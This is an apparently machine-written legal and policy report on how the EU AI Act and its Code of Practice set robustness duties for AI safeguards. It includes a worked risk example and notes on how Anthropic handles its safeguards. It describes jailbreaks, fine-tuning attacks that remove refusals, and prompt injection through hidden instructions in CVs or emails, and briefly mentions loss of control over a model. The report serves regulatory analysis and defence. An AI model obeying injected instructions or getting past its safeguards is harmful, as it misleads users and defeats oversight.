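# Can current AI safety measures meet the robustness duties of the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice?

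## The law, the safety measures and the attacks they face

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern particular uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or scores credit. A separate set of rules covers the large models on which companies now build many of these products. Providers of the most capable models must test them adversarially, by attacking them as a hostile user would, and must reduce the large-scale risks they find. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document of July 2025, explains how providers can do this and adds that their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under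 adversarial pressure".

### Models and the systems built on them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu gives alongside *Article 55*, excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

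In the answers on its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an "AI system". If one company develops a language model and offers it in a chatbot, and another uses the same model in a tool for recruiters, the chatbot and the recruitment tool are separate systems built on one model. The developer is responsible for the duties that apply to the model. The second company is the provider of a high-risk AI system and will have to put it through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. The developer's duties continue after the model is integrated into another company's product, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble.

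Among general-purpose models, the Act requires adversarial testing only of those "with systemic risk". Systemic risk means large-scale harm that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and that can spread widely through the products built on them. The first indicator is training compute. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, put the thresholds at 10^23 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training) for a general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with systemic risk. It listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as above the higher threshold. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including how autonomously it acts and which tools it can use. Under the Code, providers of models with systemic risk must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control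 over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people.

The AI Act classifies a system as "high-risk" based on its use, and a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" based on its capabilities. A modest model that ranks job applicants is part of a high-risk system but poses no systemic risk. A frontier model in a recipe app poses systemic risk, but the app is not a high-risk system. An AI agent (software that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it) can fall under both sets of rules because it is usually a system that contains a general-purpose model.

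### The safeguards

A "safety mitigation" in the Code is a measure that limits a model's harmful behaviour or misuse; "safeguard" means the same thing here. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) mentions filtering, continuous monitoring, refusal training and phased access, among others. Four kinds matter most for what follows.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The developer trains it further on examples of such requests paired with refusals, to build the tendency to refuse into its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

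A classifier safeguard is a separate detector, often a smaller model, that screens the main model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal signals. If it detects something dangerous, it can block the response, even if the main model would have given it.

In account monitoring, the provider searches for signs of misuse across many conversations and can restrict or close an account. This may come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it limits how long an attacker can keep trying.

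Limited access means that the provider restricts who can use the model or its riskier capabilities, for example by accepting only vetted customers or releasing the model in phases.

Of these measures, only refusal training is part of the model itself. The classifier, the monitoring and the access rules run on the provider's systems. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, so users can run it without those safeguards. The same set of measures can therefore be adequate for a model that the provider hosts but nearly worthless if the provider releases its weights.

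### The attacks

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should prevent. The attacker is an ordinary user who can reach the model only through the text box or the programming interface. Most jailbreaks work for only one question or a few, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are more serious because someone trying to build a biological weapon, for example, would need reliable answers to a long series of questions and could not stop to find a new jailbreak for each.

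A fine-tuning attack changes the model rather than its input. Further training, sometimes brief, removes or weakens the refusals that the developer trained in. The attacker needs either the model's parameters, which an open-weight release makes available, or access to a service that lets customers train their own variants. Stolen parameters would also allow this attack, which is one reason why Article 55 also requires providers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion.

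In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, to redirect what it does. The user has asked for nothing improper and is usually the victim rather than the attacker. If the model is a chatbot that only produces text, the damage may be limited to a misleading answer, but an agent with access to a mailbox or a payment account can do much more harm. Refusal training is not well suited to this attack because the injected instruction may look innocent on its own.

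### Who wrote the Code, and who has signed it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups, according to the Commission's announcement, carried in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Safety and Security, the chapter relevant here, applies only to the small number whose models pose systemic risk. It describes a cycle in which the provider identifies the risks, analyses and tests for them, compares the results with acceptance criteria set in advance, applies safeguards, and releases the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider then justifies its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the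 part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

The list of signatories has changed over time. Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews, counted 26 companies on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 full signatories, with eight names gone and one added since April. None of the eight was a major model developer, so the change matters less than the drop in numbers suggests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all remained on the list.

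xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter only. It has therefore accepted the part of the Code on robustness, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it was still absent in September 2026. So were DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models. These absences fall in an unfortunate place, since Meta too has released the parameters of its main models for download, and those are the models whose safeguards are hardest to keep in place.

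### What a signature is worth

A signatory can use its adherence to the Code to show compliance with the Act. In its July 2025 announcement, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes offer. A provider that does not sign must still meet every duty in the Act, and it has to find its own adequate means of compliance and submit them to the Commission for assessment.

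Adhering to the Code does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", which matters to anyone relying on a signature. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Compliance with such a standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standard covers the duty in question. The Code's drafters wrote that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Accounts of the Code often wrongly credit it with the presumption. CSET did so in July 2025, explaining that regulators would assume that adherence to the Code demonstrates compliance.

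In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, ended any remaining doubt about the legal effect of codes of practice. Its preamble states that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". For that reason, the legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that CSET had expected to follow. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It had already done so for this code, which it and the AI Board of member states found adequate.

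Signing the Code does not oblige the AI Office to start by assuming that a provider complies, as a legal presumption of compliance would. The Office can accept that a company follows the Code in general and still conclude that the safeguards on a particular model are too weak. The Code will probably also be the standard for judging providers that have not signed it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters another way.

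### The timetable

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, for models released from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
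| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The AI Omnibus set the last two dates. The requirements were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses and a year later for regulated products. But technical standards and many of the national supervisory authorities were not ready in time, and legislators judged that keeping the original dates would raise costs without good reason. High-risk systems already on the market when their date arrives are exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay is longer for some products. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

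The Omnibus did not postpone the model duties. Enforcement began on schedule, as the Commission confirmed the next day in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response.

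The transition period covers only models released before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. All four of CSET's example models qualify. Any successor released since August 2025 has had to comply from its first day on the market. The transition period will matter mostly for older open-weight models, which stay in circulation long after their developers have moved on to newer ones.

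### A duty without a number

Neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical threshold for robustness, such as a maximum share of attacks that may succeed or a minimum number of hours that a safeguard must withstand a skilled attacker. Under the Code, each provider defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk it will accept, but it must do so in advance and in measurable terms. It must also leave a safety margin to allow for errors in its assessment and for someone getting around its safeguards.

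The new ban on sexual deepfakes has the same gap, although the European Union legislators came closer to describing what they want. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it reliably, and the legislators list refusal training, content filtering and abuse detection among the options. The measures must reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to circumvent them in foreseeable ways that need no significant technical modification of the system. The ban concerns AI systems, not the systemic risks of models, so it does not define robustness for the Code. It does tie the duty to the effort an attacker must make, but the legislators again left others to decide how much reduction in likelihood is sufficient.

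A provider has to show how much effort it takes to defeat a model's safeguards, what an attacker would gain by doing so, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. No current safeguard withstands every attack, so requiring perfect resistance would keep every advanced model off the European market. Nothing in the Code suggests that its drafters intended this, because a safety margin for circumvention would be pointless if circumvention were itself a breach. Merely having safeguards is not enough either, since the word "robust" would then mean nothing.

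## Working out which robustness duties apply

What a company must prove about its safeguards depends on what it supplies. The same jailbreak can put one company in breach of Article 55, cause trouble for another under the high-risk rules from December 2027, and leave a third with no robustness duty under the Act at all. Four questions settle the matter:

1. Is the product a general-purpose AI model?
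2. Does the model pose systemic risk, either because of its training compute or because the Commission has designated it?
3. Is the model part of a high-risk AI system?
4. Has another company modified the model enough to become its provider?

The duties add up, so a company that sells a high-risk product built on its own frontier model has to meet both sets.

### The two compute thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That much computation is roughly what is needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large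 dataset. The model's actual abilities take precedence over the threshold, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations. An unusually versatile model is general-purpose even if its training took fewer than 10^23.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

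Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

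Providers are expected to estimate the compute to within 30% before the main training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be well before training ends. Compute spent on evaluations and red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) does not count. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, the compute used to train the larger model does not count either, but the compute used to generate private training data with it does. The small model can therefore be very capable and still fall below 10^25, and then only designation would bring it under Article 55.

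A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards help a provider comply with Article 55 but cannot exempt it, because the Commission considers that a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

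"High-impact" is defined by comparison with the best models of the day, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Their providers have to comply or persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and national governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The AI Omnibus of July 2026 did not change Article 51.

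### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model only if the changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not.

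If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, another company would have to use more than 2 × 10^25 operations to modify it to reach the threshold. That is enough to train a model with systemic risk. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold. A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model does reach it must notify the Commission and meet Article 55 itself.

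The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how the modification affects its safeguards. A fine-tuning attack can remove a model's refusals with very little training, far below the one-third threshold. The attacker might still meet the broader test, because a frontier model without refusals can pose a very different systemic risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could treat the modified model as a new one, but its guidelines give no example of this.

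The original provider's duties are clearer. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and that Article 55 requires it to plan for them.

### What Article 55 requires of a model with systemic risk

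The word "robustness" does not appear in Article 55. The duty comes from three of its provisions, whose wording artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks".
- Article 55(1)(b) requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use.
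- Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Point (b) is the strongest basis for a duty to resist jailbreaks. If testers find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and an attacker can easily get past its refusals, the provider has not mitigated the risk. Testing the model and documenting the results would satisfy only part of the article.

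A jailbreak could also count as a cybersecurity failure under point (d), which would then cover more than theft and intrusion. Recital 115, which Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) prints beside the article, lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things that cybersecurity protection should consider. This argument is weaker, because recitals explain the law but do not create duties. The protections that the recital suggests, such as securing servers and restricting access to the model's parameters, would also do little to stop an ordinary user from using a cleverly worded request.

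The duties last for the model's whole life, which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run. Later versions from the same provider count as the same model, so Article 55 still covers an update that makes the model more helpful but weakens its refusals.

Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no equivalent duty. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists what they must do: document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with the authorities. The documentation must cover how the provider tested the model and the results, but Article 53 does not require adversarial testing. A provider could comply with it by accurately documenting a model that has no safeguards.

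### What Articles 9 and 15 require of a high-risk system

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. These include risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Under paragraph 4, the system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Under paragraph 5, it must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address corrupted training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks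 on confidentiality.

All of these requirements apply to systems. Article 15 refers to the model only as a part that someone might attack, so a developer that supplies only a model has no duties under it. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 legal paper, makes the same distinction when it says the duties shift from protecting the model to making the deployed product hard to manipulate.

*Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) overstates this point. It says that the Act does not regulate models themselves and largely limits language model developers' duties to factsheets. That is roughly true of smaller models, but the paper overlooks Article 55.

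The company that builds a high-risk system is responsible for the model it uses, even though it may be unable to inspect that model. Article 25(4) addresses this by requiring the company and the model's supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide, so that the company can comply fully. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), reworded this rule, and breaches of it can now lead to a fine.

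### Is jailbreaking foreseeable?

The Act uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" to describe misuse of systems and harm from models. Article 3(13), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines such misuse as use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For models, the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) refers to "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as people's health and fundamental rights.

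A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A recruiter who jailbreaks a CV-ranking tool to make it write malicious software is clearly using it outside that purpose. The provider would still struggle to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable, because people have tried to jailbreak chatbots since chatbots became widely available, and they share the methods that work.

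The Omnibus supports this reading. Its ban on sexual deepfakes also refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the preamble gives foreseeable circumvention of safeguards as an example. A defined term should normally have the same meaning throughout a law, so circumvention should count under Article 9 as well. This inference could be challenged, because the preamble is explaining a single ban and the legislators left Article 3(13) unchanged, but ordinary jailbreaks fit the definition even without the preamble. Fine-tuning attacks are less clearly covered, because they modify the model, and a company that sells a hiring tool may have no reason to expect its customers to retrain it.

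Jailbreaking falls more clearly under Article 55 than under Article 9, because Article 55 applies to models whether or not a jailbreak counts as misuse. Article 3(12) defines "intended purpose" only for systems, and Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from the "use" of a model without limiting this to proper use. The provider must therefore address foreseeable serious harm even if someone can cause it only by defeating the safeguards.

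Article 55 covers only risks with a significant impact on the EU market, so the harm must be much larger than under Article 9, where unfair treatment of individual job applicants can be enough. A universal jailbreak that gets a model to give detailed help with dangerous pathogens very probably qualifies under Article 55, but a jailbreak that makes a chatbot insult someone does not.

### Does "robustness" include resistance to attack?

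Lawyers and researchers disagree about what "robustness" means in Article 15. Some read it narrowly as resilience to errors and faults, and treat attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. Others think a robust system must also withstand people who deliberately try to bypass its safeguards.

The structure of Article 15 favours the narrow reading. Paragraph 4 suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and both are remedies for breakdowns. Attackers appear only in paragraph 5, alongside cybersecurity. The recitals, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), follow a similar division. Recital 75 introduces technical robustness, and recital 76 describes cybersecurity as protection against "malicious third parties". The preamble to the Omnibus also lists poor robustness separately from vulnerability to attacks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific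 Risk Sources* (2026) has separate entries for the two in its breakdown of the risks that the high-risk requirements address.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes the broad view, describing robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties try to subvert its safeguards. It discusses non-adversarial robustness separately. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also counts resistance to manipulation as part of robustness, along with recovering from failures and handling changes in data. This broad reading is closer to how machine-learning researchers use the word, and to the Code's phrase "robust under adversarial pressure". Article 15(4) offers some support for it by mentioning faults that arise from a system's "interaction with natural persons or other systems", since an attacker is a person interacting with the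 system.

The narrow reading fits the text better, but the Act does not define the term, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the Act's provisions on robustness are still not specific enough. For many attacks, the choice of reading makes little difference because Article 15 requires both robustness and cybersecurity, but it matters in three situations.

**Attacks by authorised users.** Paragraph 5 covers only "unauthorised third parties". A recruiter with a valid login who jailbreaks the hiring tool is hard to describe that way, although the login arguably doesn't authorise anyone to alter how the tool works. Paragraph 4 would cover this attack on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading it might be left to Article 9.

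Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to the problems it lists, while paragraph 5 requires only that cybersecurity measures be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which leaves more room to weigh costs.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, added by the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but not with the robustness requirements. On the narrow reading, a provider might rely on this provision for all attacks covered by its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act. On the broad reading, it would still have to show that its system resists manipulation.

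Until a court or the Commission settles the question, a provider would be unwise to rely on the shortcut alone, because general security measures such as access controls and software updates do not show whether a language model will follow an instruction hidden in a CV.

### Four examples

A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and releases it in its own chatbot has placed the model on the market, even if nobody can obtain the model separately. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model adversarially and mitigate its systemic risks. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Articles 9 and 15 do not apply. If another company turns the chatbot into a high-risk system, the developer may have to provide documentation and technical access. Under the amended Article 25(2), it can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that the chatbot is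 not to be changed into a high-risk system.

Another developer trains a smaller model, using 2 × 10^24 operations. The model is general-purpose but falls below the threshold for systemic risk, so only the duties in Article 53 apply unless the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk. Neither Article 55 nor Article 15 requires the developer to train the model to refuse anything. If the developer also offers an image generator built on the model, the ban on sexual deepfakes applies to that product and may require safeguards.

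When a company sells a hiring tool built on a frontier model, the model's developer must comply with Article 55, and the company must comply with Articles 9 and 15 from 2 December 2027. Good results under one set of rules do not establish compliance with the other. The developer may have shown that its model rarely helps with biological weapons, but that is little evidence of whether an applicant can raise their score by hiding instructions in a CV. That attack fits Article 15(5) well because the applicant is an outsider who designs an input to make the model err. It fits "misuse" less well because the recruiter is using the tool as intended.

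The company should also check whether the developer allows the model to be used in the EU. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company sells its tool there anyway, the European Commission considers the company the model's provider. A small recruitment software firm could then be responsible for the systemic risks of a frontier model.

National authorities will normally supervise the tool, but the AI Office will supervise it if the model's developer or another company in the same group sells it.

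**A firm that fine-tunes a frontier model.** A firm uses 10^21 operations to adapt the model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations to its own customer service. This is one fifty-thousandth of the original computation, so the firm does not become the model's provider and has no duties under Article 55. If it uses the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer may count as the modifier because it still controls the parameters. Customer service is also not normally a high-risk use.

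The fine-tuning may weaken the model's refusals even if the firm did not intend it. Articles 9 and 15 would make the firm responsible for the result if it used the model in a hiring tool, but they do not require it to check for this in customer service. Only the original developer's duty to assess how others use and adapt its model then covers the problem, and the developer may never see the modified version.

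## Deciding how much robustness is enough

A provider whose model falls under Article 55 has to decide before release whether its safeguards are strong enough. The Code gives a procedure for this decision but no figures to use in it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) uses the words "sufficiently robust" in Measure 5.1. Their practical meaning depends mostly on Measures 4.1 and 4.2, under which the provider decides how much risk it will accept.

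### From a list of risks to a release decision

Every provider must assess four risks that the Code defines, as well as any others its model could pose. The first is that a model significantly lowers the barriers to acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or significantly increases the damage they could do. Cyber offence is defined similarly, but for large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, so the safeguards may have to withstand the model itself as well as its users.

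For each of these four risks, the provider must define systemic risk tiers. A tier is a level of capability, such as being able to give a science graduate significant help with a biological weapon. The provider may also use other measures to define a tier, including how the model tends to behave, but every tier must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The provider must also state what safeguards each tier would require. It does this in its Safety and Security Framework, which describes its whole approach to systemic risk.

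A model that reaches a tier can still go on sale, because the release decision also considers the safeguards around the model. Under Measure 4.1, the provider must explain and justify how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It then applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for growth in the risk (for example, if the model becomes more capable after the assessment), tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and safeguards that someone circumvents or disables. The only guidance on the margin's size is that it must be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

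Measure 4.2 allows the provider to proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, the provider must strengthen its safeguards and repeat the assessment. Until the risks are acceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

Measure 5.1 then requires safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. According to the Code's glossary, "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, so a safeguard that is not sufficiently robust cannot be appropriate.

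### Acceptable risk or the state of the art?

The glossary also defines three terms that affect how good a safeguard must be. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models currently accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The state of the art goes beyond best practice to the forefront of research, governance and technology. A measure is "appropriate" if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. An appropriate measure can be best practice, state of the art or something more innovative.

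These definitions allow two readings of Measure 5.1. On the acceptable-risk reading, safeguards are enough if the remaining risk is acceptable. On the state-of-the-art reading, they are enough if they match the best available in research and industry.

Suppose a developer combines the best available classifiers, refusal training and account monitoring, and a skilled team still finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons within a week. The safeguards match the state of the art, but the remaining risk may be far too high. If it is, Measure 4.2 prohibits the developer from releasing the model, even though nobody could have protected it better. If matching the state of the art were enough, a developer could release a model of any capability as long as no good defence for it existed.

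The opposite case is a model just above the compute threshold that offers little more help with pathogens than a textbook. Its developer relies on refusal training alone, which any determined user can get past. The remaining risk may well be acceptable, because an attacker would gain so little, but the safeguard is far from the state of the art. The Code's preamble gives some support to the stricter reading, because it states that providers will often have to use "at least the state of the art", except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The developer therefore passes if its tests rule out the risk, but may have to do more if they show only that the risk is probably low.

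A third developer offers a very capable model to thirty vetted laboratories and runs no classifier at all. Classifiers are a standard safeguard for public chatbots, but restricting access may have reduced the risk further than any classifier would. The preamble supports this approach, because it counts alternative means as an advance in the state of the art when they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

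The wording of the measures favours the acceptable-risk reading. Measures 3.2 to 3.4 require "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating models, modelling risks and estimating them, and Appendix 3.3 requires the same of techniques for testing safeguards. Measure 5.1 doesn't include the phrase, and the drafters used it so often elsewhere that they probably left it out on purpose. Under Measure 10.1, a provider is also expected to be able to justify relying on a best practice, which would make little sense if only the state of the art were acceptable.

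The state of the art still matters for safeguards, because a provider can rarely rule out a risk. A provider that uses weaker safeguards than its competitors should expect the AI Office to ask why, and a low risk estimate will be a poor answer if the estimate is uncertain. The comparison is not straightforward, because the Code does not list state-of-the-art safeguards. A provider would have to rely on published research or on outside proposals such as the Minimal Standard of the research organisation FAR.AI.

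### A worked example

The acceptable-risk reading requires an estimate of the remaining risk. Every figure in the following example is invented.

Suppose that 50 capable attackers a year try to get a model's help with a biological weapon. Each has a 10% chance of breaking the safeguards. Those who succeed become more likely to cause a disaster, by 2 percentage points. The expected number of additional disasters a year is:

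50 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.1

That is one every ten years on average. Now suppose the provider has decided to accept no more than 0.01 a year and applies a twofold safety margin, so it aims for 0.005. The break rate, *b*, must then satisfy:

50 × *b* × 0.02 ≤ 0.005

This gives a maximum break rate of 0.5%, so the provider needs safeguards that stop at least 199 in 200 attackers.

The table shows that the result depends heavily on two inputs unrelated to the safeguards. The target and the margin are the same in every row.

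| Capable attackers a year | Rise in each one's chance of causing disaster | Highest acceptable break rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 percentage points | 50% |
| 50 | 0.2 percentage points | 5% |
| 50 | 2 percentage points | 0.5% |
| 500 | 2 percentage points | 0.05% |
| 500 | 10 percentage points | 0.01% |

A safeguard can fail half the time under the assumptions in the top row, but only once in 10,000 attempts under those in the bottom row. Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Most people who consider such an attack never come to anyone's attention, and a more capable model increases the number of people able to carry one out. Researchers can estimate how much a model raises an attacker's chances by comparing how well people complete harmless laboratory tasks with and without it. But they cannot ethically test the last steps of a real attack, and disasters of this kind are too rare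 to provide statistics.

The break rate is the easiest input to measure, because a provider can hire people to attack its safeguards. But to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.5%, the provider needs about 600 independent attempts if none succeed, or about 950 if one does. Each attempt would have to match the effort of a real attacker, who might spend months on it, and no provider is likely to pay for 600 such attempts.

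Attackers also share what they find, so their attempts are not independent. A 10% break rate could mean that each attacker has a separate one-in-ten chance of success, or that each year there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, which all 50 then use. The expected number of disasters is 0.1 in both cases. In the second, however, most years would pass without a break, and the provider might conclude that its safeguards were excellent until a published jailbreak let all 50 attackers through.

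A twofold margin looks small given these uncertainties. If the provider has underestimated the number of attackers by a factor of ten, the true risk is five times the limit even though the provider met its target. A larger margin would help, but to allow for a tenfold error in both poorly known inputs, the provider would have to cut the break rate a hundredfold, to a level that no test could confirm.

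Measure 3.4 of the Code accepts estimates in words, such as a risk score of "moderate", as well as numbers, so providers do not have to do this kind of arithmetic. They may be more honest using words when the inputs are this uncertain. But a provider that calls a disaster "unlikely" has still made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how much the model helps them, and the AI Office cannot check those assumptions unless the provider writes them down.

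The provider must also judge the overall risk. If all four specified risks were exactly at the limit of 0.01 events a year, the total would be 0.04. Ten providers that were each at the limit for one risk would together expose the public to 0.1 events a year, the figure that the provider in the example found unacceptable. Measure 4.1 covers only the risks that stem from the provider's own model, so nobody has to add up the risks across providers.

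### How three developers decide

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, the company plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier set of detectors for dangerous requests and answers. Its recommendation for the industry, which is closer to the acceptable-risk reading, is that a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably get around the safeguards.

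Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. Its promises become weaker as the models become more dangerous. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, the industry recommendation is that even well-funded teams should be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably, but Anthropic's own plan is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use.

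Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks that is at least as good as all the participants in the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to break its safeguards. In October 2026 the company reported that an automated system had met this goal, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Better attacks give a better estimate of the break rate, but they don't determine what rate is acceptable.

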